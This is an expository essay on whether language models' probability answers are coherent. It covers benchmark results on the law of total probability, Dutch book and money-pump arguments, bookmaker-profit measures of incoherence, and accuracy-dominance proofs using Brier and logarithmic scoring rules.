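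This test doesn't belong among the axioms of probability, where Cho and Koshiyama list it, because the axioms don't determine which evidence supports which claim. A reasoner could become less confident in the student with every good exam, as in the case of the black ravens, and still be coherent. These reversals count against a model's grasp of evidence, but they don't support premise 2 of the disqualification argument, which requires violations of the axioms. Five quite different models also have nearly the same reversal rate, which is suspicious and could mean that some of the scenarios are flawed.

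### The law of total probability in seven recent models

In *Latent Coherence*, a single-author preprint from October, Potash (2026) tests more recent models on the law of total probability. The questions are about a *latent variable*, meaning something the model must infer. In one item, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Each source is either careful, with 85 per cent of its reports correct, or careless, with 55 per cent correct. The model is given each source's track record but not which kind it is.

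Potash asks in one request for the probability that the plant will close. In four others he asks for the probability that a source called the Gazette is careful, that it is careless, and that the plant will close on the supposition of each. No answer is visible when the model gives another. The right answers are 0.258 for careful, 0.742 for careless, and 0.114 and 0.374 for closure on those suppositions. By the law of total probability the plant should therefore close with probability

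0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Since every item has a correct answer, Potash can measure coherence and accuracy separately. For coherence he combines the model's own answers in this way, whether or not they are right, and calls the result D. He then compares D with the model's direct answer c(X), using the *residual*

r = logit c(X) − logit D, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit, or log-odds, stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so going from 1 to 2 per cent counts about as much as going from 33 to 50. Near the middle, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points. If a model got all four parts of the textile question right but gave 0.40 as its direct answer, the residual would be about 0.41.

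A residual can come from an unstable answer or from an inconsistent judgement. To separate the two, Potash put 57 of the items in three wordings, one asking for the probability of the outcome, one asking how likely it is and one asking for an estimate. If the three residuals on an item are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, they average zero, and the violations come from the wording. If all three are 0.3, the inconsistency remains however the question is worded. *Persistent incoherence* is the part of a violation that remains when the question is reworded or repeated.

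The residual of item i in wording k is r_ik = μ_i + e_ik, where μ_i is the item's lasting residual and e_ik is noise with variance σ². Potash estimates σ² from the spread of each item's three residuals around their average. That average still contains noise with variance σ²/3, so he squares each item's average, takes the mean over all items and subtracts σ²/3. The persistent residual is the square root of the result, or zero if the result is negative. A model that is coherent but very sensitive to wording should score about zero.

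| Model | Mean gap, percentage points | Mean residual | Rewording noise (σ) | Persistent residual, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
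| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The mean gap and mean residual ignore sign and cover 90 items, each in one wording. The persistent residual is calculated only from the reworded items and gives more weight to large errors, so it can be larger, as it is for DeepSeek, which is almost exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few.

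GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but can't be distinguished from each other. Opus's zero is less impressive than it looks, because its interval extends well beyond the value for GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but averaging over several wordings would remove much of GLM's incoherence, while a good part of Gemini's would remain.

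A fixed correction wouldn't remove the persistent part of the departure either, because that part varies in direction from item to item. The models' overall biases are small and differ in direction. Haiku's direct answers tend to be higher than its other answers imply, and Gemini's tend to be lower.

Direct answers tended to be less accurate when the residual was large. Within each model, the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had two to five times the average error of those with a residual below 0.1, though for GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus this rests on two and four cases respectively. Part of the correlation is guaranteed, because c(X) and D can't both be near the truth if they are far apart. Which one is further from the truth depends on the model. Where Gemini was incoherent,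 the direct answer was usually worse, while D was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek. Always trusting the same route therefore wouldn't repair every incoherent model.

Longer reasoning did not go with greater coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used between 4,400 and 7,200 and were less coherent. Those models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. For every model, the correlation between reasoning length and coherence was too close to zero to distinguish from chance. But he did not turn reasoning off, so his result leaves open whether Qwen3.8-27B would have done better in Li and colleagues' test if it had been allowed to reason.

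### What remains in the strongest models

Some violations have nearly vanished. When Potash asked separately about every state of the latent variable (careful or careless, or which of three faults a pump has), the typical answers summed to within 0.02 of 1 for all seven models. The models did similarly well when Potash checked a claim against its negation. But in Li and colleagues' test, which used three labels in the same way, Jev's answers summed to 1.14 and Qwen's to 0.71. In Cho and Koshiyama's test, the stronger models no longer made plain conjunction errors in English.

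Models also follow the law of total probability closely when they can calculate the answer. Some of Potash's items state every probability, and on the source and pump items of this kind no model's mean residual was above 0.055. Cho and Koshiyama found no deviation from the complement rule on 15 items that stated or fixed the probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25 per cent. These results are weak evidence of coherent credences, because a model that calculates every answer correctly will be coherent even if it has formed no opinion of its own.

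Even here the models made some mistakes. One item gave the test records of 300 batteries and asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if a technician imposed slow charging on it. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the rate among batteries that happened to be charged slowly, many of which came from a better production line. Its answers to the component questions were all correct and implied 0.605. DeepSeek had in effect answered a question about observed charging instead of imposed charging, and GLM did the same on the fast-charging version.

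The larger failures come when the model has to supply the numbers and combine several uncertain claims. Some of Potash's items use chains of claims about invented companies and people, with sources described only in words such as "almost always correct". Haiku's mean residual on these was 0.80 and Gemini's was 0.64. Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol did much better, at 0.23 and 0.16, but this was still the worst or nearly the worst group for both. Vague wording alone isn't enough to cause the problem, because six of the seven models stayed at or below 0.11 on equally vague pump items, where they only had to consider which single fault was present.

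It is unknown whether the complement rule still fails on everyday scenarios in the newest models. Cho and Koshiyama tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, not the versions that Potash used. Premise 2, read as a demand for exact coherence, is true of GPT-6.1 Sol, since the model's persistent residual is reliably above zero. But disqualifying its numbers on that ground means relying on a gap that averages 1.5 percentage points.

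## What Dutch book arguments show about an incoherent model

A gap of 1.5 percentage points is small, but in principle it is enough for a Dutch book. The argument that being open to a Dutch book makes incoherent credences irrational relies on a mathematical theorem and on premises about belief and choice. The theorem holds for numbers from any source, but the premises are much harder to apply to a language model.

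### The theorem and its converse

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a certain claim is true and nothing if it is false. A premise of Dutch book arguments is that someone with a credence of 0.7 in the claim considers 0.70 a fair price for the ticket and would buy or sell it at that price. In the bridge example, an agent with credences of 0.7 in the claim and 0.6 in its negation will therefore pay 1.30 for a ticket on each. Exactly one of the tickets pays 1, so the agent loses 0.30 whether or not the claim is true.

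If the numbers sum to less than 1, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead of selling them. An agent with Qwen3.8-27B's average first-token numbers for "entailment" and its negation, 0.11 and 0.42, would sell both tickets for a total of 0.53, pay out 1 on the winning ticket, and lose 0.47.

A similar book works against an agent who gives probability 0.5 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to rain and wind. The agent buys a ticket on "rain and wind" for 0.60 and sells a ticket on "rain" for 0.50.

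| Weather | Ticket bought on "rain and wind" | Ticket sold on "rain" | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | +0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Rain without wind | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |
| No rain | −0.60 | +0.50 | −0.10 |

Bets also expose incoherence that the complement and conjunction rules miss, such as credences of 0.7 in A, 0.7 in B and 0.3 in "A and B". An agent who buys tickets on A and on B and sells one on "A and B" spends 1.10 overall. If both claims are true, the agent collects 2 and pays out 1. If only one is true, the agent collects 1, and if neither is true, the agent collects nothing. The agent therefore loses at least 0.10 in every case.

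By the *Dutch book theorem*, which generalises these cases, there is a Dutch book against every set of prices that violates the probability axioms. Alan Hájek sketches the proof one axiom at a time in *Dutch Book Arguments*. An agent who puts a negative price on a ticket will pay someone to take it. An agent who prices a logical truth below 1 will sell, for less than 1, a ticket that is bound to pay 1. For additivity, suppose the agent prices tickets on two incompatible claims at p and q, and a ticket on their disjunction at r. If r is more than p + q, the agent buys the disjunction ticket and sells the other two. The payouts cancel in every case, leaving a loss of r − (p + q). If r is less than p + q, the bookmaker reverses every trade.

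The converse theorem is that there is no Dutch book against coherent prices. Coherent prices agree with some set of weights on the possibilities, so the price of each ticket equals its average payout under those weights. The average result of any package of tickets is then zero, so the package cannot lose in every possibility. Hájek points out that the Dutch book argument has no force without the converse, because a sure loss would not count against incoherent prices if coherent prices were open to it too.

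The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey stated both results in "Truth and Probability" (1926), but no proof of the converse by him survives. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published his version in 1937, and John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book only in passing, which has caused much confusion about what he meant it to show, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

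### From a sure loss to irrationality

Both theorems are about prices, not rationality or belief. To conclude that incoherent credences are irrational, we must also assume that an agent's credences determine the prices it considers fair, that bets which are fair individually are also fair together, and that being open to a sure loss is irrational. Philosophers have disputed all of these premises.

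Betting prices can differ from credences because an extra dollar isn't always worth the same to someone. Hájek imagines a person who needs one more dollar for the bus home and will gamble at terrible odds to get it. Making the prizes units of *utility* (how much the agent values an outcome) would avoid this, but the usual way of defining utility relies on a theorem that already represents the agent as having coherent credences, so the Dutch book argument would be redundant.

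The premise about combining bets is called the *package principle*, and its critics include Frederic Schick and Patrick Maher. In one of Hájek's examples, a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics. Buying a bet on Labour lowers the value of a bet on her mood, so the two bets together are worth less to him than the sum of their separate prices. A defender can't just exclude such cases, because the theorem would then not cover an agent who is incoherent only about claims that interact in this way.

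If A and B are incompatible, a ticket on A and a ticket on B together pay exactly what a single ticket on "A or B" pays. So anyone who values a package at the sum of its parts, and values equal payouts equally, has already accepted additivity, even without a bookmaker. Someone who doubts additivity therefore also has the same reason to doubt the package principle. Rejecting the principle doesn't help much in the bridge example, though. An agent who notices that the two tickets are together worth 1 can refuse to pay 1.30 for them and so avoid the loss, but it is then hard to see why the agent should still think that one is worth 0.70 and the other 0.60.

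Others doubt that openness to a sure loss matters. Most people never meet a bookmaker trying to exploit their credences, and those who do can decline to bet. It can also be reasonable to buy a bet that is sure to lose. Hesperus (the evening star) and Phosphorus (the morning star) are both Venus, so a ticket that pays out if they are different cannot win, but someone who hadn't learned this could sensibly pay a little for one. Anna Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, avoids this problem by counting an agent as incoherent only if the bets would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. The Hesperus ticket wins if we interpret the two names as referring to different planets. The bridge bets lose however we interpret "bridge" or "opened", because one ticket is still on a claim and the other on its negation.

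Even if the loss is a real danger, it may not show the relevant kind of irrationality. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes the general pattern of condemning a state of mind for the choices it leads to. Hájek reports David Christensen's objection that if a Bayesian Thought Police tortured everyone who broke the probability axioms, breaking them would be irrational in some sense, but not in the sense that probabilists care about.

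### Treating the loss as a symptom

Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on the form in which the options were offered, which he called absurd. Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt have developed this into an argument that the agent's fault is giving two different values to the same thing, and that the bookmaker's bets only illustrate it.

This is easiest to see when a model is sensitive to wording. Suppose it gives 0.8 to "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and 0.7 to "It is true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*". At those prices it buys a ticket for 0.80 and sells an equivalent ticket for 0.70. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) searches for this kind of Dutch book in language models under the name *extensionality*. Its other two searches are for violations of the complement rule and for events that get lower probabilities than smaller events inside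 them. Hájek doubts that pricing equivalent sentences differently is always inconsistent, because an agent may simply have failed to notice that two distinct sentences are logically equivalent.

Christensen moves the argument from preferences to credences. In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996) he compares two mistakes: believing P while disbelieving "P or Q", and being more confident of P than of "P or Q". If the first is a failure of reasoning, the second looks like the same kind of failure, and it would be strange to call it a flaw in what the agent wants. In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001) he objects that Dutch book arguments and the theorems about utility both depend on connecting beliefs to preferences, and that preferences are not clearly a matter for epistemology.

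Christensen replaces the claim that credences are betting prices with a weaker one, that a credence *sanctions* a price as fair. Someone with a credence of 0.7 may never bet, but the credence still justifies a price of $0.70 for a bet that pays $1. He then considers a "simple agent", who values only money and values every dollar equally. If this agent's credences sanction each bet in a set as fair, and logic alone guarantees that the bets together lose money, the credences are defective. Christensen concludes that the same credences are defective in everyone else, including people who care about other things and never gamble.

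The blog post *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that beliefs and desires can vary independently. For any incoherent agent, there could be a second agent with the same credences who wants only money from its current transactions and who meets the bookmaker. The second agent suffers an avoidable loss while trying to get as much money as possible. Its desires are not at fault given its aim, so the fault must lie in its beliefs, which the first agent shares.

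These arguments respond well to the objections that there is no bookmaker and that some people dislike gambling. They don't establish the package principle, which is still needed to get from the separate bets to the combined loss. Susan Vineberg also objects, in Hájek's summary, that "sanctions as fair" is vague, and that the ways of making it precise reintroduce preferences.

### A model that places no bets

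A language model owns no money, so a Dutch book against its outputs costs it nothing. A company that sold betting tickets at the model's prices would lose money and have good reason to correct them. But the company would lose money in the same way if it took the prices from a faulty printed list, which has no credences. We therefore can't determine whether the model's numbers are credences from the fact that someone could exploit them.

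Christensen's version needs no money, but its hypothetical gambler shares the agent's credences, so it applies to a model only if the model has credences. If we have other grounds for attributing credences to a model, a Dutch book can show what is wrong with them. Because the argument presupposes that incoherent credences can exist, it doesn't support premise 1 of the disqualification argument.

The argument also works only if the numbers belong to one agent. Christensen points out that a husband and wife can each be coherent and yet disagree, so a bookmaker could make a sure profit by betting with both, though neither is irrational. He used the example to question Dutch books that combine a person's bets at different times, but it also applies to separate sessions with a language model. The weights are the same in each session, but the preceding text may differ and may lead the model to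 play a different character. Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether its probabilities should agree across roles.

If the role is fixed and only the proposition changes, the comparison with a married couple is weak. Two sessions with the same weights, instructions and evidence are more like one person answering two questions on different days, with nothing learned in between. If the answers are 0.7 and 0.6, there is a fault either in the model's view of the bridge or in how the questions elicit it.

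### How much a bookmaker could win from 15 models

De Finetti also described betting as a game in which an agent announces its probabilities and an opponent then chooses the bets. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use a computer as the opponent. They calculate the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee from each set of a model's answers, and treat it as a measure of incoherence, not as money anyone could make.

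Let p_i be the model's probability for event i. List all the possible outcomes, and let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bookmaker chooses a stake b_i for each event, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. In outcome j the profit is the sum over all events of

b_i × (M_ij − p_i).

The bookmaker chooses the stakes that maximise profit in the worst outcome. Finding them is a *linear program*, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Without a limit on the stakes, the bookmaker could double any profit by doubling every bet, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* records only whether a Dutch book exists. Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake, counting both purchases and sales, to one ticket.

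With this limit, the guaranteed profit equals the largest gap between the model's probabilities and those of the nearest coherent forecast, meaning the one that makes this gap smallest. If π is any coherent forecast and π_i is the probability it gives to event i, the profit in the worst outcome can't exceed the average profit under π, which is the sum of b_i × (π_i − p_i). Since the stakes total at most 1, this sum can't exceed the largest single gap between π_i and p_i. This holds for every coherent forecast, including the nearest one, so the profit can't exceed the gap for that forecast. By the minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, the bookmaker can achieve this profit.

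In the bridge example, the bookmaker sells two tickets and makes 0.30, or 0.15 per ticket. The nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.15 away from the agent's number.

Andrews and Sarkar tested the models on share prices. Each model received a company's last 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, and was asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 create four ranges, which yield 14 possible events that are neither impossible nor certain. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a new session, with the same instruction describing the model as a forecaster. The sample covered 100 company-date pairs.

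In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to only 0.7833. The bookmaker buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the share's return is, so the bookmaker keeps a third of the 0.0334 difference, or about 0.011. Raising each narrow probability by this amount and lowering the wide one by the same amount would make the three numbers coherent.

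GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent of the 15 models. A bookmaker betting against it could guarantee an average profit of 0.002 per unit staked. The figure for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent, was 0.199, about the same as for a model that gave 0.7 to both a claim and its negation. Accuracy varied much less, with every model's average squared error between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

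Rounding doesn't explain even GPT-OSS-120B's errors. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, and rounding to that precision could create a profit of at most 0.00005, yet the profit was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases. Random variation doesn't explain much either. They asked this model every question five times, and it gave the same answer each time to 95 per cent of the questions, so averaging the answers helped only modestly.

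Incoherence rose with more complicated questions. Adding events that linked two companies' returns raised the bookmaker's average profit by 0.0024. Part of such an increase is automatic, since extra events can only add to the bookmaker's options. But incoherence also rose when Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of events fixed and chose more closely related ones.

Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence by a factor of about ten. For example, the person asking might say that they had drunk coffee, felt optimistic about the share, or had a phone battery at 70 per cent. Most of the seven remarks made a statistically significant difference. In one of the most harmful, the person said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was about 70 per cent. A forecaster could be influenced by such a remark and remain coherent if a higher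 probability for an event always came with a lower one for its complement. But the same remark accompanied the questions about both, and pulling both answers towards 0.7 makes their sum too large.

Telling GPT-OSS-120B how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced its incoherence, but telling it to count the returns in each range and start from those frequencies increased it considerably. Giving it a news headline about the company also made its answers less coherent.

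The incoherence nearly vanished when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in one question, and what remained was about the size of a rounding error. So the model can produce a coherent forecast for these events, but it doesn't reliably produce the same forecast when asked about one event at a time. They tested this only on GPT-OSS-120B and only on share returns, so other models may not improve as much. They also caution that they measure the coherence of a model's responses, which may not correspond to what it believes.

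### Is incoherence built into next-word prediction?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Simon Goldstein argues that no amount of extra computing power or data could make a language model a coherent *oracle*, a system that people consult for probabilities. He assumes that the model's token probabilities are "semantically coherent", meaning that they reflect one consistent assignment of probabilities to propositions. Real models often lack this property, but he shows that even a model that has it can state incoherent probabilities.

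Suppose A and B are incompatible, and the model divides its token probability among three hypotheses about how likely they are.

| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. When someone asks how likely A is, the most probable reply is "30%", with a token probability of 0.4. The most probable reply about B is "40%". But P2 and P3 assign the same probability to "A or B", so the most probable reply about "A or B" is "30%", with a token probability of 0.6. A model that always gives its most probable reply therefore answers 30, 40 and 30 per cent, although the last figure should be 70.

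Goldstein turns these answers into a Dutch book by having the model name prices in an imaginary casino for bets that pay 100 dollars. The model buys a bet on A for 30 dollars and a bet on B for 40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for 30. The payouts cancel, so the model loses 40 dollars whatever happens. If it samples its replies at random, it can also contradict itself when someone repeats a question.

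A person uncertain between the three hypotheses would average them, giving coherent credences of 0.21 in A, 0.25 in B and 0.46 in "A or B". Goldstein attributes the incoherence to a next-word predictor picking a likely statement about probability instead of calculating this average.

But a network could calculate the average before it produces its answer, and then give almost all its token probability to "21%". Goldstein accepts that such a model is conceptually possible, but replies that training works against it, because a model that predicts varied human text accurately must spread its probability over several continuations, and developers also penalise extreme predictions. This is a claim about what training encourages, which is weaker than the impossibility in his title. Developers also train models to give good answers, and good answers about probability need not be as varied as human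 text. Andrews reports that when Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for forecasting real events, its forecasts became more coherent, even though the training did not reward coherence.

Andrews and Sarkar's results also fit Goldstein's mechanism poorly. The mechanism requires a model's stated probability to vary between samples, whereas GPT-OSS-120B usually gave the same number five times out of five. If a model is almost certain to give particular answers to three questions and those answers are incoherent, its token probabilities can't all come from one consistent view. Such a model lacks the semantic coherence that Goldstein had granted. The size of the problem also varies by a factor of about 100 between models that all generate text token by token, so their shared architecture can't determine it.

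Goldstein correctly identifies an exception. A model that answers all the questions in one conversation can take its earlier answers into account, and he sees no barrier in principle to its being coherent there. As this would lead us to expect, GPT-OSS-120B gave near-perfect answers when asked about all 14 events in a single question. Goldstein suggests that each conversation may create its own agent, a "context agent", with its own beliefs and desires. The underlying model would then be no more committed to a single set of credences than an actor who plays several parts.

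He also thinks that incoherence casts doubt on whether the model has beliefs. We can explain human irrationality as noise or specific biases that interfere with a mostly sensible pattern of belief and desire, but he thinks a language model's token probabilities explain its outputs better than beliefs and desires do. He applies this even to a model with coherent internal representations, because they would not combine with desires to produce its outputs the way beliefs do in people. But the two kinds of explanation may be compatible. If a model's token probabilities for many questions about the bridge depend on a stable estimate of the bridge's age, then both the estimate and the token probabilities can explain its answers, just as both a belief and the activity of neurons can explain a person's answer.

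### Repairing the vulnerability

In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025), Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper treat incoherence as a weakness that developers can fix. According to Andrews, they observe that an adversary can exploit a language model's incoherent probabilities with Dutch books and its circular preferences with *money pumps*. In a money pump, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each exchange and ends up with what it had at the start, minus the money it paid. Andrews and Sarkar cite the paper among those that propose repairs.

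Andrews suggests using the bookmaker's guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. The penalty is zero exactly when the answers are coherent, and a computer can calculate it without data on which events happened. The penalty would not make a model accurate, since a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent would receive no penalty.

Whether repairing a model's incoherent answers gives better evidence of credences depends on the method. Replacing the answers with the nearest coherent set would give no better evidence than normalising them. Training, however, changes the model itself. If penalising incoherent answers about shares also made the model's separate answers about bridges more coherent, this would be some evidence that it had learned to connect a claim with its negation. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding models for coherence across related questions,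 but have not yet trained one this way.

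## What accuracy arguments show about an incoherent model

A second argument for probabilism starts from the idea that credences should be accurate, meaning close to the truth, and doesn't involve bets. For every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth in every possible case. Anyone with incoherent credences can therefore work out, without gathering evidence, that their credences are less accurate than they could have been.

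### The proof for a claim and its negation

The *Brier score* squares the gap between each credence and the truth value and adds up the squares, so lower is better. The bridge credences are 0.7 in the claim and 0.6 in its negation. If the claim is true, the gaps are 0.3 and 0.6 and the score is 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45. If it is false, the gaps are 0.7 and 0.4 and the score is 0.65. The coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.405 if the claim is true and 0.605 if it is false, which is better by 0.045 either way. The coherent pair therefore *dominates* the bridge credences, meaning that it is closer to the truth in every possible case.

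We can see why this always works by plotting each pair of credences as a point in a square, with the credence in the claim on the horizontal axis and the credence in its negation on the vertical axis. The ideal point is the corner (1, 0) if the claim is true and (0, 1) if it is false. The Brier score is the squared distance from the pair's point to the ideal corner. Coherent pairs sum to 1, so they form the diagonal between these two corners.

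The incoherent pair P = (0.7, 0.6) lies off the diagonal. The perpendicular from P meets the diagonal at Q = (0.55, 0.45). P, Q and either corner form a triangle with a right angle at Q, so by Pythagoras's theorem

(P to corner)² = (P to Q)² + (Q to corner)².

Moving from P to Q therefore lowers the score by the squared distance between them, 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, whichever corner is ideal. The perpendicular from any point in the square meets the diagonal somewhere between the corners, so every incoherent pair has a coherent pair that dominates it. If a pair's sum differs from 1 by e, the improvement is e²/2, so a pair that sums to 1.1 could improve by only 0.005.

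The argument also depends on the converse, that nothing dominates a coherent pair. The distances from a point on the diagonal to the two corners add up to the length of the diagonal, the shortest route between them. Any other point closer to one corner must therefore be further from the other.

### The general theorem

The same proof works for any finite list of claims. Each possible case is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and the weighted averages of these points form the region of coherent lists. An incoherent list lies outside this region. Because the region is convex, the lines from its nearest point to the incoherent list and to any possible case meet at a right angle or wider. Moving to the nearest point therefore lowers the Brier score by at least the squared length of the move, whichever case is actual. For example, someone who gives 0.6 to "rain and wind" and 0.5 to "rain"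 should move to 0.55 for both.

| Weather | Score of 0.6 and 0.5 | Score of 0.55 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Rain without wind | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| No rain | 0.610 | 0.605 |

De Finetti proved the result for the Brier score. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce turned it into an argument for probabilism from accuracy alone, replacing the Brier score with a list of conditions that any measure of inaccuracy should meet. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved the result for every continuous, *strictly proper* measure that is a sum of scores for each claim. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends it to measures that are not sums of this kind.

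### Why the measure must be strictly proper

A scoring rule is strictly proper if anyone with a credence of p expects a better score from announcing p than from announcing any other number. Predd and colleagues illustrate this with a credence of 0.6. Under the Brier score, someone with that credence expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for announcing 0.6, and 0.2425 for announcing 0.65. A rule that uses the absolute difference between the announced number and the truth value, instead of its square, is not strictly proper. Under that rule, the same person expects a penalty of 0.48 for announcing 0.6, 0.47 for announcing 0.65, and the lowest penalty, 0.40, for announcing 1.

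The theorem fails if distance from the truth is measured by the plain gap, even though that measure looks natural. The bridge credences get a penalty of 0.9 if the claim is true and 1.1 if it is false, and the coherent credences 0.55 and 0.45 get the same penalties. For any credences in a claim and its negation, the two penalties add up to 2, so no pair can dominate another. The result is worse with three evenly matched horses. Coherent credences of one-third in each have a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 whichever horse wins, while incoherent credences of 0 in each have a penalty of 1 and so dominate them.

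Defenders of the argument therefore need a reason to reject such measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) summarises the one Joyce gave in 2009. If a measure isn't strictly proper, someone with a certain coherent set of credences would expect a different set to be at least as accurate. They could rationally switch, so their original credences are never the only rational response to the evidence. But according to Joyce, every coherent set is the only rational response to some possible evidence. (Knowing that each horse has a one-in-three chance of winning seems to be such evidence.) Hájek has criticised this argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it. Someone who doubts probabilism could ask why incoherent credences can't also be the only rational response to some evidence. In 2016 Pettigrew gave a different argument for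 strictly proper measures. It starts from the idea that accuracy is closeness to the ideal credences, and from a suggestion of Ramsey's that connects accuracy with calibration.

### Does dominance oblige anyone to change?

Different strictly proper rules give different replacements. The *logarithmic* rule penalizes a credence of x by −ln x if the claim is true and by −ln(1 − x) if it is false. Under this rule, the replacement for 0.7 and 0.6 with the largest guaranteed improvement is about 0.555 and 0.445. This is very close to the Brier score's replacement, and every coherent pair with a first number between about 0.53 and 0.57 dominates the original under both rules. But Aaron Bronfman has pointed out, in unpublished work, that there may be cases where no single set of credences is better than the original under every acceptable rule, and where the replacement given by one rule could receive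 a very high penalty under another. It might then be reasonable to keep the original credences.

One reply is to argue for a single rule, as Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew did for the Brier score in 2010. Another is that the incoherent credences are defective on every rule, even if nobody can say which replacement is best. The second reply may not show that the agent should adopt any particular replacement, but it is enough to show that something is wrong with a model that gives 0.7 and 0.6.

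Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object that the dominating credences may fit the evidence worse, and the encyclopedia illustrates their point with the same numbers as the bridge example. A trick coin has a known 0.7 chance of landing heads, and someone has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair that dominates theirs on the Brier score has a credence other than 0.7 in heads, contrary to the evidence. Joyce and Pettigrew have both replied. It seems relevant that a 0.7 chance of heads implies a 0.3 chance of tails, so the 0.6 already conflicts with the evidence. The sensible repair, 0.7 and 0.3, doesn't dominate the original pair, because if the coin lands tails it scores 0.98, which is worse than the original's 0.65. So the theorem can show that a set of credences is faulty without identifying the right correction. Likewise, if a language model's 0.7 rests on good evidence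 about the bridge and its 0.6 on a misread "not", moving the 0.7 to 0.55 makes the good number worse.

Another objection to the accuracy argument concerns cases where your credences affect whether a claim is true. In one example, a mind-reader who controls the claim's truth makes it true if your credences are 0.8 in the claim and 0.1 in its negation, and otherwise makes your credences inaccurate. Switching to a coherent pair would make you less accurate, because the switch would change the facts. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the argument doesn't apply in such cases. A forecast that many people act on could have a similar effect on an event, but a model's output can't change the date a bridge opened.

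The other objection, which Jennifer Carr first investigated, concerns the list of claims. Someone who gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation has a Brier score of 0.5. If they had no opinion about the negation, their score would be 0.25, which is better. Averaging per claim avoids this, but then the way to get the best score is to have opinions only about logical truths. So the theorem compares credences over a fixed list. A person's opinions roughly supply such a list, but for a language model the list depends on what somebody decides to ask.

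### The theorem applied to forecasting models

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used the logarithmic rule to measure how incoherent a model's forecasts are. They treat the forecasts as prices in a market. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to q earns ln q − ln p if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it is false. These amounts are exactly what a forecaster would gain on the logarithmic rule by replacing p with q. The trader chooses new prices for all the related claims so that the smallest possible total gain is as large as possible. If x is the forecast for a claim and y the forecast for its negation, this guaranteed gain is

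−2 ln(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)).

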